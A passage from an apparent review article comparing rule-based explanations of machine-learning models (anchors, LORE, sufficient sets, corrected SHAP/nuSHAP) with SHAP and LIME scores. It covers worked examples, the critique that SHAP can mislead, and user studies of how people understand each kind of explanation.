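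Numeric features such as income cause a separate problem, because the software first divides their values into bins. A rule can require only that a value lies in the same bin as the applicant's. Suppose a lender approves everyone earning more than $70,000, and the bins divide incomes at $60,000 and $80,000. An applicant earning $75,000 shares a bin with people on both sides of the lender's limit. If half the people in that bin earn more than $70,000, a rule that fixes the income bin has a precision of 0.5, and adding unrelated features won't raise it.

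Ribeiro and colleagues state that a rule matching the case exactly is always a valid anchor, but a rule made of bins can't match an income exactly. Seldon warns that when features are binned, there may be no rule that reaches the precision threshold. Its software then returns the failing rule with the highest coverage, so users need to check the precision printed beside the rule. The software also stores the precision after each added condition and variations of the case that meet the rule but get a different prediction. Both help a reader judge where the rule fails.

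### Conflicting rules

Two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same case. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice, because each anchor has high precision and their method for choosing a set of anchors favours those with little overlap. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated the original set-up with four types of model on the same three datasets. It collected the anchors for every case in the validation data and found conflicts in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The share of pairs with opposite predictions that could both apply to the same case ranged from 0.25% for a random forest on the re-arrest data to 9.4% for logistic regression on the lending data.

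Siala and colleagues counted conflicting pairs of rules, not affected people. A pair counted as conflicting if its conditions were logically compatible, even if no real person met them all. High precision limits how often two opposing rules can apply to the same case, because one of them must be wrong whenever they do. If each rule covers 10% of cases and is wrong for at most 5% of those, the two can overlap on no more than 1% of all cases. That limit holds only if the precision is accurate for real cases, and the software measures it on artificial variations.

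The choice of variations matters for images and text too. To explain why a network recognised a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and placed another picture over the rest, which produced beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies. The anchor showed that the network didn't need a realistic dog, but they acknowledge that these variations don't allow comparisons between images. In 50 restaurant reviews, Lopardo and colleagues replaced words with a language model's suggestions instead of a placeholder. The anchors became longer, but their words still matched the theory well.

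### Adding rules for the opposite decision

LORE (local rule-based explanations) gives a rule for a decision along with rules for reversing it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts with copies of the case and uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly recombine and alter their feature values. In the paper's main experiments, the algorithm produced about 1,000 similar cases, with a target of half receiving the same decision and half the opposite one. LORE then fits a small decision tree to these cases. The path that the original case follows through the tree becomes the rule. Paths to the opposite decision become counterfactual rules, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes to the case.

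In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The rule attributes the refusal to an age of at most 25, a job as a clerk and an income of at most 900. Under the counterfactual rules, an income above 900 or a different type of job would have led to approval.

A decision tree also has to test one of two interchangeable conditions first. For the lender who accepts either A or B, an accurate tree could test A first and approve everyone who meets it, so the rule for an applicant who meets both would mention only A. But the counterfactual rule would be that the lender refuses applicants who meet neither condition, which shows that B matters too, a fact an anchor would leave out.

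Guidotti and colleagues criticise anchors for making the user choose a precision threshold and describe their own method, LORE, as parameter-free, although they had to set the number of artificial cases and other details themselves. LORE also explains the tree, whose decision may differ from the model's, whereas an anchor always gives the model's own decision. On the German Credit data, the tree's decision matched the model's for 92.5% of the cases it was supposed to explain.

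### How much one rule reveals

Even a correct anchor may allow few firm conclusions about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions the model could otherwise have made on a sample of other cases. They prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can isolate each sampled case in a tiny region and give it any prediction without changing the rule's overall precision.

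The anchor becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, or if the precision is exactly 1. Sampling alone can't confirm a precision of 1, because it may miss rare exceptions. SHAP is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth and informative when the depth has a limit.

This is a demanding standard because it concerns what a user can rule out with certainty. An anchor means only that a new case picked at random from those the rule describes has about a 95% chance of getting the same prediction, provided the variations resembled real cases.

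Günther and colleagues also note that SHAP values are unique for a given model and case, whereas anchors may not be. Rule-based summaries of a whole model can differ too. *CFIRE* (2025) compares methods that build these summaries by combining explanations of single cases. In one example, anchors produced five rules with up to three conditions each, while CFIRE described the same model with two rules of at most two conditions each.

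Another approach is to report every short rule. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) does this for language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. One kind of rule lists documents that guarantee some property of the answer, no matter which other retrieved documents the model receives. The paper's algorithms look for all valid rules, but finding the shortest ones requires more checking.

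A complete search of this kind would report both conditions for the lender who accepts either one. For the five equal columns with the link broken, it would report ten rules of three conditions each. The reader would see that the columns are interchangeable, but the explanation would be longer than a SHAP chart with five bars.

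## Do rules and SHAP scores pick out the same features?

Rules and SHAP scores often pick out the same features, but a feature that determines a prediction on its own can have a SHAP value of zero, while features that aren't needed in any rule can have large values. The clearest examples come from logic-based explanation, which requires a rule to hold in every case rather than meet an anchor's 95% threshold.

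### Sufficient sets and relevant features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, define this for a set $S$ and a case $v$ as

$$\forall x:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

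A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so the informative sets are the irreducible ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed. An irreducible sufficient set is called an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

For the lender who requires four conditions, an applicant who meets all four has one irreducible set, which contains all four. For the lender who accepts either of two conditions, an applicant who meets both has two irreducible sets, each containing one condition. Both conditions are relevant, although an anchor would include only one.

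A feature's relevance depends on the case as well as the model. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of four conditions, and an applicant meets only the fourth. Meeting the fourth condition guarantees approval, so the other three are irrelevant for this applicant, though they could decide the outcome for someone else.

Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that could reverse the prediction if their values changed. Changing an irrelevant feature is therefore never necessary to get a different prediction.

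An anchor may leave out a condition the model requires, as in the earlier example where 97% of applicants met it. A sufficient set must include that condition, because a single exception breaks the guarantee. But the guarantee also covers combinations of values that no real case has, and it can be hard to check. In the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) described fast methods for decision trees but only some practical success with neural networks.

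Numerical predictions need a tolerance too. In the linear credit model, any change to income or history changes the score at least slightly, so without a tolerance every feature the model uses is relevant, however small its weight, and relevance alone doesn't rank the features.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé and colleagues use a small decision tree to show that SHAP values and relevance can disagree completely. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2. The tree has these rules:

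- If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1.
- If feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 0 or 2, the output is 0.
- If feature 1 is 0 and feature 3 is 1, the output is 4 when feature 2 is 0 and 7 when feature 2 is 1.

In the case being explained, the three features have the values 1, 1 and 2, so the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees this output by itself and is the only relevant feature. All 12 combinations of values are equally likely, which makes the features independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP agree. The expected outputs are

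$$v(\varnothing)=\tfrac{17}{12},\quad v(\{2\})=\tfrac{5}{3},\quad v(\{3\})=v(\{2,3\})=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

and $v(S)=1$ for every set that contains feature 1. The six orders of arrival give:

| Order | Step for feature 1 | Step for feature 2 | Step for feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −8/12 | +3/12 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | +6/12 | +3/12 | −14/12 |
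| 3, 1, 2 | +6/12 | 0 | −11/12 |
| 3, 2, 1 | +6/12 | 0 | −11/12 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | +0.083 | −0.5 |

Learning feature 1's value always moves the expected output to 1. Before feature 3 is known, the outputs 4 and 7 are still possible and keep the expected output above 1, so learning feature 1 lowers it. Once feature 3 has ruled those outputs out, the expected output is 1/2, and learning feature 1 raises it. These decreases and increases cancel, so feature 1 gets a SHAP score of zero. A waterfall chart would show no bar for it, even though it is the only feature that must change for the prediction to change.

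The SHAP scores also depend on outputs that don't affect this case's sufficient set. Marques-Silva changes the output of 4 to 2 and the output of 7 to 3. Feature 1 is still the only relevant feature, but the SHAP values become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, which puts feature 1 first.

The outputs have to be chosen carefully to make a score exactly zero, but not to make the order of the scores badly misleading. If the 7 were a 6, feature 1 would get 0.056 and feature 3 would get −0.444. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a smaller example with two features, in which the relevant one scores 0 and the irrelevant one 0.25. The same thing can happen in models whose output varies continuously.

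For a single sufficient feature, this cancellation can occur only if the model has outputs both above and below the prediction being explained. If the model outputs only 0 or 1 and the prediction is 1, learning that feature's value can never lower the expected output, so its SHAP value is positive. Features that are sufficient only in combination can still have SHAP values of zero in such a model.

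Marques-Silva's group checked all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features to see how common such disagreements are. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 12%, a relevant feature scored zero for at least one input.

The problem looks more common when counted by function than by case. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions, but in only 1,664 of the 1,048,576 cases, or about one in 630. These functions also aren't a sample of the models that people train, so the rates don't carry over to practice.

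### The argument that SHAP misleads

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva began this line of criticism with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Later that year, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Their argument has three premises:

1. A feature matters for a prediction only if it is relevant. Fixing an irrelevant feature is never needed to secure the prediction, and changing it is never needed to reverse the prediction.
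2. People take a SHAP value of zero to mean that a feature has no importance, and a larger absolute value to mean that it has more.
3. For some models, exact SHAP values give zero to a relevant feature or rank an irrelevant one above it.

They conclude that SHAP can lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction. Computing the values more accurately wouldn't help, because even the exact values can mislead. Létoffé and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

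The third premise follows from arithmetic, as the tree shows. The second describes a common reading that the Shapley axioms don't support. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any group, but other features can also score zero. In the tree, feature 1 scores zero even though it changes the expected output in all six orders.

A defender of SHAP would reject the first premise. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and that explanation can include irrelevant features. In the tree, the average output is 17/12 because some cases get a 4 or a 7. Feature 3's value rules out those outputs, which helps explain why this case is below average, even though feature 1 would have ruled them out anyway.

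The same goes for the applicant who met only the fourth of four conditions. SHAP gives that condition 0.234 and each of the other three −0.057. The negative scores are reasonable because failing those three conditions left the applicant with fewer ways to qualify. But they would mislead an applicant who took them as advice, since meeting those conditions would not have changed the decision.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) anticipates the defence that a negative score shows a feature pushing against the prediction. It replies that an irrelevant feature plays no part in either setting or changing the prediction. This reply assumes the first premise again, because it measures a feature's part only by what happens once the decisive features are fixed.

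No defender of SHAP appears to have published a direct reply to the critique. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, defends XAI methods in general. It objects to what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't rely on these methods until researchers have settled exactly what the methods measure. The essay accepts such criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research.

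The critique holds for people who want to know which features guarantee a decision or could reverse it. For them, a score of zero on the decisive feature is a serious failure. But the critique doesn't show that SHAP fails at its intended task, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

### Two correct explanations of one text

The idea that scores and sufficient sets give different information about a model is older than the critique. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an invented model that rates film reviews. The model gives 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

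For a review containing both "very good" and "nice", the smallest set of words that produces the rating is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" scores about three times as high as "very", although removing "nice" wouldn't change the rating. Marques-Silva's group would call that an error. Camburu and colleagues accept both the word set and the Shapley values as explanations, because "nice" would matter more than "very" if "good" were missing.

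Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Neighbourhood explanations, such as Shapley values, average a feature's effect over many altered versions of the case. Pointwise explanations, such as sufficient sets, concern the unaltered case.

Sufficient sets can also leave out features the model uses. Another invented model adds up the sentiments in a beer review, with a maximum score of 1. The review calls the appearance "amazing" (+1), the smell "good" (+0.6) and the taste "bad" (−0.6). The words "amazing" and "appearance" are enough to produce the final score of 1, so the explanation omits the good smell and the bad taste, which cancel out.

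Camburu and colleagues test sufficiency by deleting all the other words at once. The stricter definition used by Marques-Silva's group would add "good" and "smell" to the set, because deleting only those two words would lower the score to 0.4. "Bad" and "taste" would still count as irrelevant. But "bad" has a Shapley value of −0.23, so a reader who wants to know about the complaint learns more from the Shapley values.

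Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, measured how much scores and rules differ in practice by comparing anchors with LIME, which also scores each word but doesn't use Shapley values. For the earlier model that checks for "good", or for both "not" and "bad", LIME gave weight to all three words and the most to "good". The anchor was just "good", the same as for a model that checks only for that word.

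Lopardo and Garreau then trained logistic models on three sets of reviews. These models give each word a known weight, so their most important words are also known. If an anchor contained three words, for example, they compared those words with the model's top three, and did the same for LIME's top three. The table shows the average overlap, where 1 means identical sets.

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
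|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

The test defines importance as a word's weight, which favours LIME because LIME estimates weights. The rules could still be correct despite the low figures for anchors, since many different sets of words can be enough to keep a review positive. But the words in an anchor are not reliably the most heavily weighted ones.

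### A Shapley value for sufficiency

Marques-Silva's group blames the misleading scores on SHAP's value function, not on the Shapley value itself. Their first repair defines $v(S)$ as the precision of a rule that fixes the features in $S$. In the three-feature tree, feature 1 then gets 0.5 and the others get 0. The repair doesn't help with yes-or-no models, where the applicant's three irrelevant conditions would still get −0.057 each.

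Their full repair, which they call the corrected SHAP score, uses a value function with only two values:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Its score is the proportion of feature orderings in which this happens, so scores are never negative and add up to 1. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same kind of game in 1954 to measure the power of voters, crediting the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

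In the three-feature tree, feature 1 has a corrected score of 1 and the others have 0. Replacing the outputs 4 and 7 with 2 and 3 does not change these scores. In general, a feature's exact corrected score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

Computing the score requires checking many sets for sufficiency, which is impractical for complex models. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) therefore presents nuSHAP, a program that checks sets against a sample of cases. It counts a set as sufficient if every sampled case that matches the explained case on those features gets the same prediction. It averages over enough random orders of arrival to keep each score within 0.0015 of the exact value with at least 98.5% probability.

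That guarantee applies to the sample, not the model. Marques-Silva gives an example with seven sampled cases and four yes-or-no features. The case being explained has a 1 for every feature. The irreducible sets are feature 1 alone and features 2 and 4 together, so the corrected scores for features 1 to 4 are 2/3, 1/6, 0 and 1/6. Adding one case with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and the opposite prediction means that features 2 and 4 are no longer enough without feature 3, which becomes relevant with a score of 1/12.

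### How well the two rankings agree

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of the SHAP package on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They explained 50 cases from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST, and gave nuSHAP the same samples as SHAP. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the two rankings' top feature, then their top two, and so on up to the top five, halving the weight at each step.

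Mean agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 on the tabular datasets and was 0 on MNIST. The lower figure comes from ranking SHAP values with their signs. The table instead ranks them by absolute value, as SHAP charts do, and includes the average agreement for a random order.

| Dataset | Features | Mean agreement | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
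| Spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| DNA | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement between the two rankings was above the random level on all ten tabular datasets, so Marques-Silva and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that there is essentially no correlation. They also find it surprising that agreement never reached 1, which it can't do under their measure. The measure is a sum that stops after five features, so its maximum is 0.97, or 0.94 for Iris, which has four features. The highest values they recorded equal these maximums, so some of the rankings probably matched perfectly.

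Even so, the two methods often pick different top features, and on MNIST they almost never agreed. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and the measure counts only exact matches.

The experiment can't show which ranking is better. Marques-Silva and colleagues say nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead, but they define a misleading score as one that conflicts with relevance, and nuSHAP's value function is designed to prevent such conflicts. Lopardo and Garreau's test had the opposite bias because it used weights as the standard, and rules did badly on it.

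### Corrected scores still share credit

The corrected score removes irrelevant features from the ranking but still splits credit among interchangeable ones. For the lender who accepts either of two conditions, whichever is added first completes a sufficient set, so each condition scores 0.5 for an applicant who meets both. If there were twenty such conditions and the applicant met them all, each would score 0.05.

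For a lender who requires both conditions, whichever is added second completes the requirement, so each again scores 0.5. The corrected score always gives these two lenders identical charts because it ignores how common the conditions are, whereas SHAP did so only when the conditions had suitable frequencies.

The corrected score can distinguish a necessary feature from features that substitute for each other when a model contains both kinds. One of Marques-Silva's trees has two irreducible sets for the case in question, features 1 and 4 and features 3 and 4. Feature 4, which appears in both sets, gets a corrected score of 2/3, while features 1 and 3 get 1/6 each.

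Duplicate columns distort this ranking, much as they distort SHAP's. Suppose a lender requires a high income and a long credit history, and an applicant has both. Income and history each get a corrected score of 1/2. Now suppose the database stores income in five identical columns. If nuSHAP checks sufficiency on real applicants, knowing any one of those columns is enough to know the other four. History then completes the sufficient set unless it is added before all five, so its score rises to 5/6, and each income column gets 1/30. Income is as necessary as before, but each of its columns now scores a twenty-fifth as much as history.

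## What do people understand from scores and from rules?

Researchers usually test an explanation by forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a given case. Someone who understands the model should also be able to predict its output for cases the researchers haven't explained. Most experiments that compare scores with rules have used LIME scores or the weights of a linear model, so there is less evidence about SHAP.

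### Anchors and short lists of LIME scores

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in 2018 and tested them with simulated users and with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations, then at one explanation, then at two. At each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new cases. Each student used anchors on one dataset and LIME on another, so each result comes from about 13 people. The LIME explanations had at most five terms, and the anchors had one to five conditions.

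Students could answer "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only if they were very confident. On the adult income data, after one explanation, all the predictions that anchor users made were right, compared with 68.3% for LIME users. But anchor users made predictions for only 43.1% of the cases, compared with 89.2% for LIME users. After two explanations, 87.4% of anchor users' predictions were right, compared with 89.9% for LIME users. Anchor users were still much faster, taking 10.5 seconds per prediction, while LIME users took 37.8.

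The re-arrest data showed the opposite pattern. The two groups were about equally precise after one explanation (97.8% for anchors and 98.1% for LIME), but the anchors group was much more precise after two (95.8%, compared with 72.9% for LIME).

Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives a rough count of right and wrong answers per 100 cases:

| Data and number of explanations | LIME: right | LIME: wrong | LIME: no answer | Anchors: right | Anchors: wrong | Anchors: no answer |
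|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, one | 61 | 28 | 11 | 43 | 0 | 57 |
| Adult income, two | 71 | 8 | 21 | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Re-arrest, one | 54 | 1 | 45 | 24 | 1 | 75 |
| Re-arrest, two | 46 | 17 | 37 | 43 | 2 | 55 |

LIME users gave more right answers in all four comparisons, but in two of them they also gave far more wrong ones. If the students had guessed on the cases they skipped and got half of them right, LIME would have led in two comparisons and anchors in the other two. Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they didn't know the answer, because a rule states which cases it covers. That is more valuable to someone who can leave a case undecided than to someone who has to decide every case.

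Anchors did best in another test, with a model that answers questions about pictures. Anchor users were right in 93.0% of their predictions for one picture and 98.9% for another, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% for LIME users. For the first picture, LIME users were right less often than people who had seen no explanation (61.5%). Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and many said applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights.

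Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every case. They ran 39 tests with 32 undergraduates, using the adult income data and short extracts from film reviews. The model was right in half of the cases, so participants could not do well by guessing the true answer instead of the model's. To measure the improvement, Hase and Bansal had participants predict the model's answers before and after seeing explanations.

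On the income data, average accuracy before the explanations was 70.7%. LIME, again limited to five features, raised it by 11.3 percentage points, and anchors raised it by 5.0. Only the gain from LIME was statistically significant (p = 0.014). On the film reviews, both gains were below 2 points.

This doesn't establish that LIME helped more than anchors, because each gain on the income data has a margin of error of about 9 points. Hase and Bansal also tested five methods on two kinds of data, so the significant result is one of ten. If none of the methods worked and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one p-value that low.

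The results also varied with whether people could see the explanations while they answered. In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 explained cases and then predicted new ones from memory. In another test, they predicted the output for an altered version of a case while looking at the explanation of the original. Anchors raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the first test and 5.7 in the second, while LIME raised it by 5.7 and 5.3. None of these four gains was significant, but a larger experiment has since found that people have trouble remembering rules.

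### Remembering rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) recruited 340 people online to predict the output of neural networks. One network classified wines as low or high quality, and another classified mushrooms as poisonous or edible, each from six attributes. The explanations were global, describing the whole model instead of a single prediction. One group saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, another saw a decision tree, and a third saw sometimes one and sometimes the other. Each kind of explanation agreed with the network on 90% of the cases in the experiment.

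Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some with it hidden. Hiding the decision tree reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines and from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms. Hiding the weights did not significantly change accuracy.

Neither format was better on both datasets. For wines, people relying on memory were right 72.3% of the time after learning the weights and 63.9% after learning the tree. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation were right 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest the results differed because the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships and because the more complex mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints than the more complex wine tree.

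In a second task, participants tried to reverse the network's prediction by changing one attribute. They succeeded less often than in forward simulation. For wines, the success rate was 43.6% with weights and 26.8% with the tree, and for mushrooms the formats didn't differ significantly. The tree's rules stated exact thresholds, but these only approximated the network's, so crossing one didn't always change the network's prediction.

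The experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Some participants saw weights for three attributes and others for six, and the trees had two or three levels. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. This is some evidence that people can use six weights as well as three, but six is few compared with a SHAP chart for a model with 20 or more features. The participants were also a select group, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check.

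Before this experiment, the researchers had asked 24 students to think aloud while using the explanations. Several of those who saw weights looked only at the biggest contributions. One dismissed the contributions of acidity and sulphur dioxide to a wine's score as fractions, and another looked mainly at a mushroom's height and width. This shortcut works when a few features dominate, but in the earlier example with 41 features, a reader who ignored the 40 small contributions would miss 20 of the 25 points separating the applicant from the average.

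### SHAP and anchors for loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025) directly compared SHAP with anchors in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to approve or refuse loan applications. A random forest gave advice based on 11 features of each application.

Of six groups of about 48 people, one received no advice and another received the model's advice without an explanation. The other four received the advice with an explanation: SHAP scores, an anchor, three similar applications, or three altered applications that would have changed the model's decision. Cau and Spano computed the scores with a version of SHAP that works for any model and drew a bar for each of the 11 features, coloured by whether the feature favoured approval or refusal. They generated the anchors with a precision threshold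 of 95% and showed each rule's precision and coverage beside it.

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it. A decision counted as correct if it matched the true outcome in the data. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP scores to produce the most accurate decisions, but found no significant advantage over the other kinds of help. SHAP raised the odds of a correct decision by an estimated 40% (p = 0.035), which missed the stricter threshold of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The altered applications came closer (p = 0.015). No other kind of explanation, including anchors, showed any sign of improving accuracy.

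The result for SHAP is inconclusive because a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. The task was also a poor test of whether people understood the model. Cau and Spano deliberately chose eight applications of which the model got only five right, although it was right 83% of the time on its full test set. Participants who received its advice decided correctly about 52% of the time on average, whereas always following the advice would have given 62.5%. On the three applications the model got wrong, only 15% to 28% of these participants decided correctly. To do well, they needed to know when the model was wrong, which neither a SHAP chart nor an anchor is designed to show.

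People didn't favour either format in their comments. Eight of those who saw SHAP scores called them helpful, while ten wanted to know how the model had arrived at the weights. Twelve of those who saw anchors found them useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand or missed the reasoning behind the rules. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how easy to understand they rated the explanations.

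### Misreading the sign of a SHAP value

SHAP can also mislead people about what would happen if a feature changed. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, asked online workers whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. Each group had 20 participants, who each practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more.

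| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 41.4% |
| None | 48.6% |

People with SHAP scores did no better than people who guessed. The sign of a SHAP value can mislead people about whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. In the earlier credit example, a short history had a SHAP value of −30, but a longer one would have raised the score. LIME estimates how the output changes as a feature changes, so the sign of its weight is a more direct guide.

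SHAP did better in a different task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues showed participants plots of the scores for 1,000 cases and asked them whether the model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners. Participants were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP and 48.0% with LIME. This kind of error can leave an unusual pattern at one age in a plot of many SHAP values, but a single explanation would hardly reveal it.

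LIME was clearly better for one question and SHAP for the other, so the experiments comparing anchors with LIME don't show how anchors would compare with SHAP.

### Legal experts' opinions

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether explanations would help a bank's customers use their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, such as the right to contest some fully automated decisions. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations for two refused applicants, one the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one it had misclassified.

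All nine experts saw a global SHAP ranking, and most found it unhelpful. They said it lacked information about the individual customer and would be hard for an average person to understand. One suspected the chart was misleading because it seemed to suggest that moving money from savings to checking would improve the chance of a loan. The model treated the two accounts as separate features, but the expert thought of the customer's money as a whole.

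The eight experts who judged SHAP charts for individual decisions had mixed opinions. One found the chart somewhat useful, another found it uninformative, and two thought it might mislead people. Several would have preferred a written explanation. One pointed out that the chart could at least show customers where to ask further questions.

Only four experts saw rules from LORE, which gives one rule for the decision and another for reversing it. Their ratings of how well they understood the decision ranged from not at all to very well. All four found the presentation unclear, particularly about how changing another feature would affect the rule's threshold.

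The experts generally thought that the explanations didn't give customers enough information to check whether a decision was lawful and fair. The study had too few participants to rank the methods, and it measured opinions rather than understanding. Its most useful evidence for the comparison is that experts found rules hard to interpret too, even short ones.

### Why the results conflict

The four experiments that compared scores with rules differed in most parts of their design:

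| Experiment | Scores | Features scored | Rules | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME | Up to 5 | Anchors | Predict the model's output or give no answer |
| Hase and Bansal | LIME | 5 | Anchors | Predict the model's output for every case |
| Bin Rawshan and colleagues | Linear weights | 3 or 6 | Decision trees | Predict the model's output, then reverse it |
| Cau and Spano | SHAP | 11 | Anchors | Approve or refuse loans |

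Differences in the task probably explain much of the conflict between the two studies that compared anchors with LIME. Both used the adult income data, student participants and about the same number of features. In the study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people could give no answer when an anchor didn't apply, which kept guesses from lowering their precision. Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case, so when an anchor didn't apply, people had to guess or rely on what they already knew.

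Whether the explanation is local or global matters for the same reason. An anchor explains one prediction and often covers only a small share of other cases, while a global decision tree gives an output for every case. So the success of decision trees on the mushroom data doesn't show that anchors would have worked equally well. The results for linear weights in that experiment may not apply to SHAP values either, because the weights stayed the same for every mushroom and SHAP values change from case to case.

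The data also affects which format works better. A linear model can describe a steady increase with a single weight, but a tree needs several thresholds to approximate it. If a feature matters only above a threshold or in combination with another feature, a short rule may describe the model better.

People's preferences don't reliably show which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions of the model's output. Most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study preferred anchors, but this preference isn't evidence that they understood the model better.

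### Finding the most important feature

No one in these experiments had to name the most important feature from a set of nearly equal SHAP values. The closest test of how people read a ranking used a different attribution method. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a credit model with seven useful features and three columns of random noise. Fifty-five online workers saw a bar chart of the ten features, with the names hidden, and had to remove the three least important. In 94% of cases they chose the noise columns. People can evidently read a bar chart when the unimportant features have clearly lower scores, but these workers didn't have to choose between similar bars at the top.

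In an example from Hase and Bansal, a neural network classified a sentence from a film review as positive. LIME listed five words, all with small weights (below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91). The anchor contained only the word "bittersweet". When Hase and Bansal changed three of LIME's five words, including "bittersweet", the network's prediction became negative.

After people had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 answers about the altered sentence were right, and no method improved on the answers they had given before. LIME's tiny weights gave readers no reason to expect the changes to matter. The anchor didn't help either, because it no longer applied once "bittersweet" was gone. This example shows that both a list of small scores and a one-word rule can leave people unable to predict the effect of a change, though a single example can't establish how common such failures are.

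There is even less evidence about correlated features. Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists SHAP and another scoring method and asked them to look for problems in a dataset. One problem was that several features carried the same information, and only three of the 11 mentioned it, according to Chen, Johnson and colleagues. This suggests that even specialists can overlook redundant features, but the study had no comparison group without explanations and didn't test rules. Chen, Johnson and colleagues later studied redundant features using computer programs instead of human participants.

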